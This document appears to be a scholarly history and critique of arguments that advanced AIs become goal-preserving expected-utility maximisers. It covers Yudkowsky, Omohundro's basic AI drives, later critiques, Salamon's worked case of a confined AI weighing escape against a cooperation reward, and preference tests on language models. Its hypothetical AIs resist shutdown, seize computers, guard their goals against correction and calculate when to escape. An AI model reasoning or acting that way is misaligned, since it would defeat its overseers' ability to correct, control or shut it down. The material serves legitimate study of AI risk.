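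Yudkowsky used the same argument against the claim that an intelligent machine would rig its own pleasure signal. The AI evaluates a possible future by how well it would fulfil the AI's present supergoals, and a future in which the AI merely enjoys a rigged signal would fulfil them badly. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would evaluate its rewrites in the same way.

This gives an AI with a single, clearly defined set of supergoals a good reason to keep them, but it doesn't explain why an AI would have such a set to begin with. A system with several competing drives might approve a change while one drive was in control and regret it under another. Yudkowsky thought people were like this, and he called the human goal system a "godawful mess". He expected a Friendly AI to be tidier because its programmers would make it so. His network was therefore mainly a standard for designers, although he did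 predict that all real AIs would pursue goals of some kind.

### The case against imagining AIs as people

Much of the book attacks anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to non-human things. A person punched on the nose clenches his fists before he has time to think. Yudkowsky suggested that a young AI might only observe that a fist had bumped into its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it knew more about people, it would realise that the attacker meant to hit it and that the fist would follow it if it moved. It might then politely ask him to change his goals so that he no longer valued punching it.

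The AI would have a reason to hit back only if it worked out that people are less likely to attack someone who retaliates, and that fewer attacks would serve its supergoals. It might still decide not to retaliate, since the onlookers would probably want to destroy a machine that had punched a human. Similarly, if someone who hates technology pulled out 1 GB of the traffic AI's memory, the AI would register that it had less memory than it needed to model traffic, but it would not automatically think that anyone was attacking it.

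Yudkowsky took from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides the point that organisms carry out adaptations and do not try to maximise their fitness. People have an instinct to retaliate, for example, because ancestors who had it did better. He illustrated the point with an imaginary adding machine that thrives when it turns the numbers it receives into 67. It adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, and so appears to be aiming for 67. Then it receives 61 and adds 8. This is hard to explain if the machine is trying to reach 67, but it makes sense if the machine has a separate reflex for each number and has not yet evolved a good one for 61.

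Yudkowsky concluded that selfishness, resentment and the urge to rebel are complicated products of evolution that will not appear in a program by accident. An AI without them would have nothing to suppress, because its goals would be about other things.

The adding machine, however, makes it harder to assume that an AI will be a maximiser. It behaves like a maximiser over a range of familiar cases and then fails, as a system assembled by trial and error might well do. Yudkowsky avoided this difficulty by planning to design his AI deliberately. He thought that even an AI bred by artificial selection on mental tests would probably end up with the supergoal of solving whatever problem was in front of it. But selection for test results could also produce a collection of reflexes that work on the tests, as it did for the adding machine.

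Removing revenge and selfishness from our picture of an AI does not settle what remains. Yudkowsky assumed that a well-organised system of goals would remain, but on Drexler's account, the idea of an agent that rationally pursues its goals is itself an idealised picture of a human being.

Few readers adopted the terms "supergoal" and "subgoal". Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, a post to a mailing list for futurists, complained that people were still asking the questions they had asked in 1999. He had expected them at least to find the distinction useful, whatever they thought of Friendly AI. He also quoted John K. Clark, who had written that the goal hierarchy would not matter unless the AI found its own existence "intrinsically more desirable" than oblivion. Yudkowsky questioned the word "intrinsically", since in his scheme an AI could protect itself purely as a means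 to another goal.

### Smiley faces and a utility function

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay dated May 2004, Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make people smile might acquire a utility function that it could satisfy by "tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces". An AI built around a reward button might likewise fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward. He also mentioned an AI that tiles the solar system with paperclips, as something nobody would want. The essay came three years before Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs would become expected-utility maximisers, so Yudkowsky cannot have taken the vocabulary of utility functions from that argument.

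The essay's main proposal was an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was, and in that sense he wants box B.

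In this proposal, Yudkowsky did not describe what people want as a utility function. He wrote that people's wishes can be "muddled", as when someone would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. A clear, strong wish held by 10% of humanity might count for more than a muddled preference held by 60%. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. The procedure for working out what people want could also rewrite or replace itself.

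Yudkowsky wanted one thing, which he called an "abstract invariant", to stay fixed while the AI rewrote itself. He thought that keeping it fixed was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was choosing an invariant that did not automatically wipe out the human species. But he also listed building a self-improving system with no fixed target, for instance by directed evolution, as an easy way to wipe out humanity. So in 2004 he thought that a safe design needed a stable utility function, but that a careless design could produce a dangerous AI without one.

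The sentence about smiley faces also assumes that training gives an AI a utility function. People train the AI on a task, and it "acquires" a utility function that differs from the one they had in mind. Yudkowsky's point was that the function might be the wrong one. He did not discuss whether training would produce a utility function at all, which is close to what Turner questioned in 2022.

### From pursuing goals to steering the future

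In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky also remarked that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading name and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, told the story behind the phrase. In 2002 he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and an acquaintance, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that Yudkowsky still took the human mind as his starting point for AI. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would be too hard for human engineers to understand and build.

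Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that makes certain outcomes happen. If C has to happen, then B, which leads to C, has to happen earlier, and so does whatever leads to B. The effect neither thinks nor evolves, so it gave him a third example to compare with intelligence and natural selection. He concluded that each of the three "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimisation process, and intelligence was one kind. He said he was unsure of the order of events, but the 2004 essay shows that he had the idea by then.

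Yudkowsky preferred this description to talk of goals because a goal suggests somebody who wants something, and people then imagine the AI wondering whether its goals are wise or realising that the programmers meant something else. It is much harder to imagine the physical effect in his story doing this. The new picture also made him more pessimistic. In 2001 he had recommended Friendliness as a precaution, but was unsure whether a superintelligence could turn everything it could reach into paperclips. Now he saw an AI as a model that connects actions to outcomes, plus a utility function over those outcomes, and thought it would pursue whatever outcomes the function ranked highest. He concluded that a design of his from 1997 would have turned everything into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

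Yudkowsky made the same case to a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter on AI and global catastrophe. He dated the draft August 2006, before Omohundro's argument (Yudkowsky, 2006), and posted it on his website in 2007 (Yudkowsky, 2007). Oxford University Press published it in 2008. He again discussed anthropomorphism, using the example of magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, where the artist finds the woman attractive and doesn't consider whether a giant insect would.

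In the chapter, Yudkowsky advised against asking what "AIs" in general will want, because possible minds differ so widely. He also thought it was a mistake to look for reasons why an arbitrary optimisation process would be kind to people. Natural selection, for example, is a powerful optimisation process that has no feelings towards anybody. He saw the task as choosing a particular process that people could justifiably expect to do good.

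In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky (2007) blamed his earlier term "supergoal" for some of the proposals he kept receiving, in which a superintelligence would need only one simple aim, such as increasing complexity. He had meant "super" in the sense of "parent", which is consistent with his 2001 definition of a supergoal as the root of a network, but people had taken it to mean the greatest goal of all.

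Yudkowsky pointed out that a utility function can have any number of terms, and that human values would need many. A mother does not love her daughter because it increases the complexity of the universe, and an AI that really wanted complexity would keep looking after finding that families are complicated. Leaving out a single value could be disastrous. In this use, "utility function" was a more accurate term than "supergoal" because it did not imply that values are simple.

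### How much the new vocabulary assumed

A process can steer the future without maximising expected utility. It only has to make outcomes that rank high on some scale more likely than they would otherwise be. For example, an agent that always picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad would refuse to give up a certain good outcome for any chance of a better one if there were even a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. Such an agent can steer the future very effectively, but it violates the continuity axiom, so no utility function over its outcomes fits its choices. Natural selection also steers, without a model of the world or any plans. Yudkowsky went from "steers the future" to "has a utility function over outcomes" within a single post, without arguing for the extra step. He defended expected utility as a standard elsewhere, notably in his 2008 posts on the Allais paradox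 and a later essay on coherence.

Commenting under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Roko objected that his own mind was not an optimisation process of this kind, and that he had seen no evidence that minds turn into one when they modify themselves. He also thought that being simple to describe mathematically was a poor reason to build a utility maximiser.

Another commenter asked for an example of a mind that was not a utility maximiser. Roko offered a program that switches a tiny universe back and forth between states A and B forever. If its utility function covers only the states, it should switch to B only if B is at least as good as A, and switch back only if A is at least as good as B. It must therefore be indifferent between them, so its utility function doesn't explain why it keeps switching. Shane, another commenter, proposed a function that assigns a utility of 1 to the alternating pattern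 and 0 to everything else. Roko replied that every agent is trivially a maximiser if utility functions can cover whole histories.

Yudkowsky replied that it should be obvious that he did not regard humans as expected-utility maximisers. He added that some problems in Friendly AI, such as preserving people's self-determination, were hard to express in those terms, but that "the insight is the insight". He therefore accepted that a mind could be intelligent without being a maximiser. He did not address Roko's question about self-modification in this reply.

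A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* raised a different worry, that an agent maximising a function is "motivationally frozen" because it will never knowingly change the function, so nothing it learns can alter what it cares about. Yudkowsky had treated the same property as a safeguard in 2001. It is a safeguard only if the designers get the function right or build in the kind of uncertainty about supergoals that he recommended then.

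The philosopher Colin Allen criticised the optimisation picture for leaving out the engineering. He was responding to Yudkowsky (2012), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter that opens with the same paragraph as the 2006 draft. Allen said that advising people to choose a powerful optimisation process with the right target was like a stockbroker advising them to "buy low, sell high". Engineers start from the systems they already have and improve them through repeated testing. He thought superhuman AI might pose quite different risks depending on whether it came from explicit, top-down reasoning or implicit, bottom-up processes.

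Yudkowsky deliberately abstracted away from this difference because he wanted conclusions that would hold for any powerful AI. The abstraction works well for the warning that a capable system with the wrong target is dangerous, because that warning doesn't depend on how the system represents the target. It is much less suited to predicting whether a particular way of building AI will produce a system with one stable target. The chapter's reference list is little help with that prediction. It includes Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and a probability textbook, but neither von Neumann and Morgenstern nor Savage.

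## Omohundro's argument that self-improvement produces expected-utility maximisers

Yudkowsky's goal network was mainly advice to designers, whereas Steve Omohundro predicted that an AI that could improve itself would become an expected-utility maximiser, whatever design its makers had started from. He ran a company, Self-Aware Systems, that was trying to build a self-improving AI. He gave the fullest spoken version of his argument at a conference in San Francisco in September 2007, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the long version. A shorter paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), appeared in a conference volume in 2008 and concentrates on how such systems would behave.

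The argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever a system is trying to do, it needs space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do useful work. For almost any goal, more of these resources means better results.
2. A vulnerability is a feature of the system that makes it use up resources for no benefit, judged by its own preferences.
3. Competition removes some vulnerabilities, because rivals profit from each other's mistakes. But it puts pressure only on the mistakes that someone is currently exploiting.
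4. A system that can examine and rewrite itself can also look for vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet, and it has a reason to remove all those it finds.
5. A system with no vulnerabilities behaves as a rational economic agent, choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

Omohundro concluded that neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers would all converge on the same kind of agent if they could improve themselves. He said economists' model of the rational agent described people poorly but would fit AIs much better.

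### From axioms to vulnerabilities

Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage had started from axioms. Omohundro thought axioms were a weak basis for predicting an AI's behaviour, because an AI that had developed in a complicated way need not obey any particular set of them. He found it more convincing to show that breaking them leaves a system worse off.

Omohundro's argument improves on the claim that preferences ought to be transitive, which a person can reject by saying she doesn't mind if hers aren't. If intransitive preferences waste energy, any system that needs energy has a reason to get rid of them, whatever anyone thinks rationality requires. The argument depends on whether the system would really waste energy this way, and whether satisfying the expected-utility axioms is the only way to avoid it.

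Omohundro's main example was an agent that prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. In his version, the agent uses up time and energy driving between them. Suppose instead that each trip costs $1, that the agent starts in Palo Alto with $100, and that it always finds the next city worth the fare. It pays $3 to go to San Francisco, then Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, where it has $97 and the same preferences as before. After 33 rounds it has $1 left. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

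No utility function over the three cities can represent this agent's preferences. It would have to give Palo Alto a lower utility than San Francisco, San Francisco a lower utility than Berkeley, and Berkeley a lower utility than Palo Alto, so Palo Alto's utility would have to be lower than itself.

But the agent loses its money only if it considers each leg separately. Suppose only three legs are on offer and the agent can stop at any point. In San Francisco, it knows that if it went to Berkeley, it would go on to Palo Alto. It is therefore choosing between staying in San Francisco with $99 and ending up in Palo Alto with $97, and it prefers to stay. It has spent $1 on a move it wanted, and its preferences are still circular. Omohundro argues that looking ahead leads a system to repair its preferences, but in this case looking ahead makes the repair unnecessary.

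An agent that did want to repair its preferences would have to choose which one to reverse. If it reverses its preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, Berkeley becomes its favourite city. Reversing either of the other two makes San Francisco or Palo Alto the favourite. All three repairs stop the loop, so avoiding waste gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another. Two copies of the same system could therefore choose different repairs and end up with different goals.

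Omohundro thought vulnerabilities in choices under uncertainty were more important, since most real decisions involve uncertainty. These vulnerabilities are "Dutch bets", sets of bets that an agent accepts even though together they lose it money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives each horse in a two-horse race a 60% chance of winning. It will pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $120 and pay out only $100. The agent can avoid this loss by making its probabilities add up to 100%.

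Omohundro told his audience that a theorem covered all these cases, and that an agent without such vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. He put the mathematics in an appendix to the long paper, and the proof there has a gap.

### Why a self-improving system would go further than evolution

Omohundro illustrated the limits of natural selection with a bird that had attacked his family's car. The bird mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have had more offspring, and the habit would have died out. He explained human irrationality the same way, as a set of flaws that show up mostly in situations our ancestors rarely met.

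A self-improving AI could imagine situations that had never happened, notice that it would behave wastefully in them, and change itself in advance.

The bird is an awkward example of a vulnerability, though. Omohundro counted its attacks as waste partly because they produced no offspring. Natural selection favours reproduction, but the bird may not have been aiming at it. It was trying to drive off a rival and mistook what it saw for one. A system can find waste in itself only if it has a standard for judging its behaviour as a whole.

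Omohundro assumed that an advanced AI would have a goal. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, and added that he didn't care what the goal was or how the system worked inside. His argument therefore applies to any system that chooses its actions this way, whatever its design. It doesn't apply to a spam filter that sorts messages without considering the effects of sorting them, however accurate the filter becomes. Because Omohundro started with systems that already choose actions by their effect on a goal, he had much less to prove to reach expected-utility maximisation than if he had started with an arbitrary neural network.

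In the same talk, he said that an AI would have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Suppose a flaw would cost an AI $3 if somebody exploited it, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody will. Removing the flaw is worth 0.3 cents. If finding and fixing it takes a cent's worth of computing time, a sensible AI leaves it alone. Under Omohundro's condition, self-improvement would then stop before the AI had become a perfect maximiser, because fixing the remaining flaws would cost more than it was expected to save.

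### Making goals explicit and protecting them

A system without vulnerabilities might only behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro also expected advanced AIs to become explicit maximisers, and gave a separate argument for this.

Programmers might at first leave an AI's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. The AI would realise that later versions of itself would make further changes, and that those versions could serve its present goals only if they knew what the goals were. It would therefore want to write the goals down clearly. It would also need to record how much each goal matters, because goals can conflict. Suppose an AI likes both chess and checkers, valuing a game of chess at 3 and a game of checkers at 1. If it has time for two games of chess or five of checkers, it should play chess, for a total of 6 against 5. A utility function contains these weights.

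The argument gives an AI a good reason to keep a clear record of what it cares about, but the record need not be a utility function. An AI could instead write down a set of rules, or a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unordered, and pass that on to its successors. Omohundro's case for a utility function in particular depends on his earlier claim that anything else is wasteful.

Omohundro argued that once the AI had written down its utility function, it would protect that function from change. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who gives it the goal of burning them. By the agent's present standards, this would be far worse than losing interest in books. In slides for a 2011 talk, he stated as a theorem that rational systems will not change their utility functions. He listed the assumptions he needed, including that the agent loses something by changing itself and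 that its mind is external to its environment, as in Hutter's AIXI.

With these assumptions, Yudkowsky's 2001 point that an AI would judge any change by its present goals becomes a short calculation. Let $V$ be the most utility the agent can expect, by its present function, if it keeps that function. If it adopts a different one, its later actions may happen to serve the old function equally well, but they cannot serve it better. The change also has some cost $c$. The agent can therefore expect at most

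$$V - c < V$$

and it keeps the function it has.

All three exceptions in the 2008 talk arise because real machines store their utility functions in physical memory, where other agents may be able to inspect them. An agent might have the peculiar goal that its own stored function should have the value zero, and would then rewrite the function. An agent very short of memory might delete the parts of its function that deal with situations it never expects to meet. Omohundro thought both cases were unlikely.

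He credited the third exception, which he found more interesting, to Carl Shulman. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and then show the function to its rivals. Suppose a rival is considering stealing something worth 10 to the agent, and the agent would lose another 4 by retaliating and recover nothing. An ordinary maximiser would not retaliate, and the rival knows it. If the chance of theft is therefore 50%, the agent's expected loss is 5. If a visible desire for revenge lowers the chance to 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7, so the new function leaves the agent better off by its original standards.

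In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added more examples. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a company's products, a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law. He still thought most situations in which a system would want to change its goals were rare and artificial. But such bargains require only another agent that has enough money or power to make an offer and can check whether the system has kept its side.

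He also considered whether a chess robot would tamper with its own measure of success. It would if its utility function were a count of wins stored in its memory. His remedy, like Dewey's three years later, was to base the utility function on events in the world, in this case the games the robot actually wins.

### The drives

Omohundro told the 2007 conference that a rational self-improving system is a device for turning resources into expected utility. He expected such a system to use its resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and look for new ways to get utility from them. He called these four tendencies drives because an AI would have them unless its goals specifically opposed them.

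Omohundro's standard illustration was a chess-playing robot. If someone switches it off, it can't play chess, so it will try to stop them. More computers would help it play better, so it may break into other people's. Nobody has to program self-protection or greed into the robot, because both are useful for winning at chess.

Omohundro argued that the efficiency drive leads to what he called the resource balance principle. In a well-designed body, a little extra space should benefit the heart as much as the lungs. If it would benefit the heart more, the heart should be larger and the lungs smaller. An AI would divide its memory in the same way, storing a rare encounter with a tiger in detail if the memory might save its life and storing nothing about an event that will never matter again.

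Omohundro argued that forbidding self-improvement would not work because a capable system would try to get around the prohibition. If its designers gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build another machine to do the forbidden computation. This assumes that the system still has a goal that favours self-improvement. Without one, it would have no reason to evade the prohibition.

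Benson-Tilsen and Soares later described the arguments for these drives as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to express them mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Bostrom also developed the idea of these drives.

### What limited computing power leaves of the argument

By 2011 Omohundro was giving much more attention to how much computation rationality requires. "Full rationality is too expensive," he wrote in the slides for his talks that year, and real systems would therefore often have to be irrational. They would be irrational only in certain ways, because they had been shaped for a purpose. Evolution shapes animals to survive, and engineers shape AIs to do a job.

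In a set of slides, Omohundro (2011) proposed that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best mind their computing resources allow, and he labelled this a conjecture. In 2007 he had presented convergence as the outcome of a general argument, supported by a theorem about agents with no vulnerabilities. Because the theorem describes agents that already have no vulnerabilities, even a perfect proof of it would not show that self-improving systems become such agents.

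His 2012 paper used small examples to show which designs become worthwhile as computing power grows. The simplest is a corridor with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right. The best program always moves left, and more computing power could not improve on it. On a small grid with a reward in the middle, reflexes that move the agent towards it are enough. Learning becomes useful when the designer doesn't know something about the environment, such as which of two levers pays out more often. The agent should try both for a while and then stick with the one that seems better.

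The program in the corridor has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's adding machine. If someone swaps the reward and the punishment, it will keep walking left into the punishment, whereas an explicit maximiser that could see the change would turn round.

Omohundro also expected extra computing power to bring diminishing gains. The first increments let a system model the broad structure of its surroundings, and later ones add only subtle improvements. A designer should stop adding power when the next increment would use resources worth more than the gain. Suppose the first doubling of computing power brings a gain of 8 and uses resources worth 1, the second brings 4 and uses 2, and the third brings 2 and uses 4. The designer should stop after two doublings. Omohundro used this reasoning to explain why insects survive alongside mammals with much larger brains. It also implies that the pressure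 towards full rationality weakens as a system approaches it.

Omohundro still expected the drives to apply to limited systems almost as strongly as to perfectly rational ones. Even insects whose behaviour is entirely pre-programmed avoid predators expertly. His view is plausible, and it makes expected utility less important to his warning than his 2007 presentation suggested. If an insect can protect itself without a utility function, an AI can too. To warn about self-protective AI, we need only assume that the AI is good at reaching its goals in a range of situations.

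Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, argued from the designers' incentives. He asked readers to imagine designing Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, where mistakes kill people and the designers have every reason to optimise the system as well as they can. This argument doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself. But designers who want the best possible missile defence will build a system that is good at intercepting missiles, and it doesn't follow that the system has preferences about anything else.

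### The 2012 assessment

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined Omohundro's thesis as part of a study of well-known predictions about AI. They split it into a weak claim, that an AI of a generic design could end up with the drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would.

They considered the weak claim almost certainly true. Omohundro had described a path by which an AI with an ordinary goal could come to improve itself, adopt a utility function and seek resources, and every step helped it achieve the goal. The strong claim requires other paths to be unlikely, and they thought this needed assumptions he had not defended.

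They tested the thesis on people. If AIs could have any motivation that people have, and the thesis holds for AIs in general, people should show the same tendencies. Yet people are not expected-utility maximisers, they seldom work on becoming more rational, many turn down high-powered careers, and some give up mental sharpness for other pleasures. One reader replied online that this last example proves little, because an agent that values pleasure should sometimes trade a useful ability for it. That seems right, but it doesn't affect the more general observation that people have long known about their inconsistencies and have mostly not tried to remove them. However, people cannot edit their own brains, whereas Omohundro's AI can edit its code, and it is hard to say how much of our tolerance for inconsistency comes from that inability.

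The three also doubted that an AI able to edit itself would choose to become a maximiser. It could get only part of the benefit, because exact calculation takes too much computation, and it would be putting its values at risk. They called maximisers "totalitarian", because a maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An AI that began with a loose collection of values might reasonably fear that it would omit one when writing the function, and that its successor would never put it back.

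The expected loss from this risk can easily exceed the waste that the change would prevent. Suppose an AI achieves 0.1% less than it otherwise could because of its inconsistencies. Turning itself into a maximiser would end that loss, but carries a 1% chance of omitting something that accounts for half of what it cares about. The expected loss from the change is then 0.5%, five times the benefit. An AI could make this calculation and decide to remain inconsistent. It would have reached that decision by weighing outcomes by their probabilities, so an agent can apply expected utility to an important choice without adopting it for every choice.

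An agent might well lose little by being inconsistent. People fall for extended warranties and marketing tricks, but almost nobody keeps paying to repeat the same cycle of trades until their money runs out, because they notice or become suspicious. A perfect maximiser would find even a small avoidable loss unacceptable, but an agent deciding whether to become one is not yet a maximiser and may not care. This objection is central because Omohundro had to show that a flawed system would want to remove its flaws by its own present standards.

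Armstrong and his colleagues also suggested that groups of agents might agree to give up individual rationality for the sake of cohesion. For example, two AIs might work together more easily if each kept its promises without recalculating whether to do so every time. A defender of Omohundro could reply that a maximiser would also keep its promises if it valued the partnership enough. But its partner would have to check that it still did, and might prefer an agent that keeps its promises without recalculating.

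Even if an AI did become a maximiser, they did not think this alone would make it dangerous, since any series of decisions maximises some utility function. The frightening predictions hold mostly for maximisers with fairly simple goals. They thought it was reasonable to assume simple goals, because human morality would be very hard to encode and most of the goals people proposed for AIs were simple.

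They also noted that critics kept suggesting easy ways to avoid the danger, and that proponents of the arguments had found a flaw in every suggestion. They took this as a sign, though not proof, that the arguments were hard to counter. This supports the weak claim better than the strong one, because a failed fix shows that a particular design could still go wrong but gives little information about how often it would.

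Their most favourable judgement was that Omohundro's work could be valuable even if its prediction was false. Economists use supply and demand curves to describe simplified people, and his rational agent could serve as a similar simplified model of AI. The designer of a real system could explain how and why it departs from the model, and people could then judge whether the departure makes it safer. Used this way, the model gives no probability that a real AI will resemble it, so a writer who defends it as a simplification cannot also rely on it as a forecast.

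### Maximisers that would rather cooperate

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) accepted the rational-agent model but argued that the drives are less threatening when an AI might be able to defeat humanity and cannot be confident of it. A weaker AI is less likely to succeed if it attacks, so it also has less motive to attack.

Anna Salamon explained the idea with a worked case in a talk on joint research that she described as mostly Shulman's. Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, imagined a young AI that its makers have confined. It thinks that an escape attempt has an 80% chance of winning it the whole universe and a 20% chance of getting it shut down. If it cooperates, it receives a reward. It should try to escape only if

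$$0.8\,U(\text{universe}) + 0.2\,U(\text{shutdown}) > U(\text{reward})$$

If an AI values the universe at 100 and shutdown at 0, an escape attempt with an 80% chance of success is worth 80 to it. The AI cooperates if the reward for cooperating is worth more than the attempt, so with a reward worth 50, it tries to escape. If better security cuts its chance of success to 30%, the attempt is worth only 30, and the same reward is enough to keep it cooperating.

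How much an AI values the reward depends on how soon it has all it wants. Salamon considered AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for the maximum, an AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If the maximum is as many copies as the whole universe can hold, the 10% chance is worth 100 billion times as much to the AI as the guaranteed share. Both AIs are perfect expected-utility maximisers that want resources, but the first would be easy to bargain with and the second nearly impossible.

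An AI with an even higher maximum might be cautious again. Most of its expected utility could come from a tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources than the visible universe contains. It would then want most to run physics experiments, and owning a thousand times more of the universe might not make it a thousand times better at them. Salamon concluded that Omohundro's resource drive was general but weaker than people might expect.

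Shulman therefore suggested that if people could not make AIs reliably safe, they might still build ones whose goals take few resources to satisfy, and make credible promises to satisfy them. Salamon acknowledged that this approach is fragile. In the example, the AI prefers a promised reward worth 90 to an 80% chance of the universe. But if it thinks there is only a 70% chance that people will keep their promise, the offer is worth 63, which is less than the chance of the universe is worth, so it tries to escape. An AI that is nearly certain of winning has little reason to bargain.

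She gave two reasons for assuming that the AI would have a utility function. One was that people would find it convenient to build a system that works out for itself how to reach an outcome. The other was that optimising for an outcome seemed to be a stable end point, a claim for which she cited Omohundro's 2008 paper. His prediction was contested, but she used it as a premise, citing it in a sentence before turning to her own subject.

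### Testing the prediction on language models

Omohundro's argument concerned systems that redesign themselves, but part of his prediction, that preferences become more consistent as AI becomes more capable, can be checked on systems that don't. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking language models which of two outcomes they preferred, with "A" and "B" as the only allowed answers. The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions. Because a model may give different answers to the same question, they repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often each outcome was chosen.

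They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce these frequencies. Their statistical model gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average utility one unit above $y$ and both have a spread of 1, a language model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

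Such utilities fitted the choices of larger and more capable models better. Circular preferences like the one among the three Californian cities became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a loop, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin. The more capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its possible outcomes. On open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

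These results fit Omohundro's expectation that capability and consistency go together, and they count against the idea that systems built from neural networks must have very inconsistent preferences. They are not evidence for his mechanism, because none of these models had searched its own code for vulnerabilities and removed them. People had trained them, largely on human writing, and a model that has learned which outcomes people generally regard as better will rank outcomes fairly consistently. In the open-ended questions, there was also a considerable gap between ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking.

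The method also forces a choice between two answers, so a model that has no preference between two outcomes, or cannot compare them, must still pick one. This makes the method poorly suited to finding violations of completeness. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, raised a broader problem with using surveys to measure the cultural values of language models: the preferences the models expressed were highly unstable across different ways of presenting the questions.

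Such instability would be a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense. If a model prefers A to B under one wording and B to A under another, a trader who controls the wording can charge it to swap A for B and charge it again to swap back. A test that keeps the wording fixed would show no loop in that model's preferences.

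## The coherence theorems: how they were taught and what they prove

Omohundro told his audience that a theorem connected expected utility with the avoidance of waste. Yudkowsky taught the same connection through a puzzle about human choices. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, a blog post dated 19 January, adapted Allais's problem to make the arithmetic easier. Readers first chose between these two options:

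- 1A: $24,000 for certain.
- 1B: a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and otherwise nothing.

They then chose between these:

- 2A: a 34% chance of $24,000, and otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 33% chance of $27,000, and otherwise nothing.

Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. In both pairs, the option with the larger prize pays more on average, by about $2,206 in the first pair and $750 in the second.

The second pair amounts to a 34% chance of facing the first pair. A 34% chance of 1A is 2A, and since 34% of 33/34 is 33%, a 34% chance of 1B is 2B. In the other 66% of cases, a person gets nothing whichever option she picks, so by the independence axiom those cases should not affect her preference. Anyone who prefers 1A should therefore prefer 2A, but most people prefer 1A and 2B. As with Allais's original figures, no utility function over money fits both choices, so valuing the last $3,000 less than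 the first $24,000 does not explain them.

Some readers tried to explain the choices by need. One imagined someone who will die without a $20,000 operation. She should take 1A, because certain survival beats a 97% chance, but she should also take 2A, because a 34% chance of survival beats 33%. Her need therefore doesn't explain why someone would choose 1A and then switch to 2B.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Allais's conclusion that the axiom was wrong. He thought the people were wrong, and he wanted a better reason than mathematical elegance. "There is always a price for leaving the Bayesian Way," he wrote. He illustrated this with a game in which a switch starts at A. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and if it shows more than 34, the game ends with no prize. Otherwise, five minutes later, he pays out 1A or 1B, depending on the switch.

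Before noon, the player faces the second pair of options and pays a penny to move the switch to B. The die shows 12, so she now faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Her strategy is dominated, because someone who never touched the switch would have won the same prize on every roll and been one or two cents richer.

Several readers objected. One said they would happily pay both pennies without regret. Another pointed out that the choices are consistent if certainty has its own utility, which must be worth more than about $2,206 if every dollar counts equally. A third asked whether a probability of 0.999 would count as certain. If it does, the bonus for certainty has to be some function of probability, and nobody had suggested one.

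### Dropping the independence axiom

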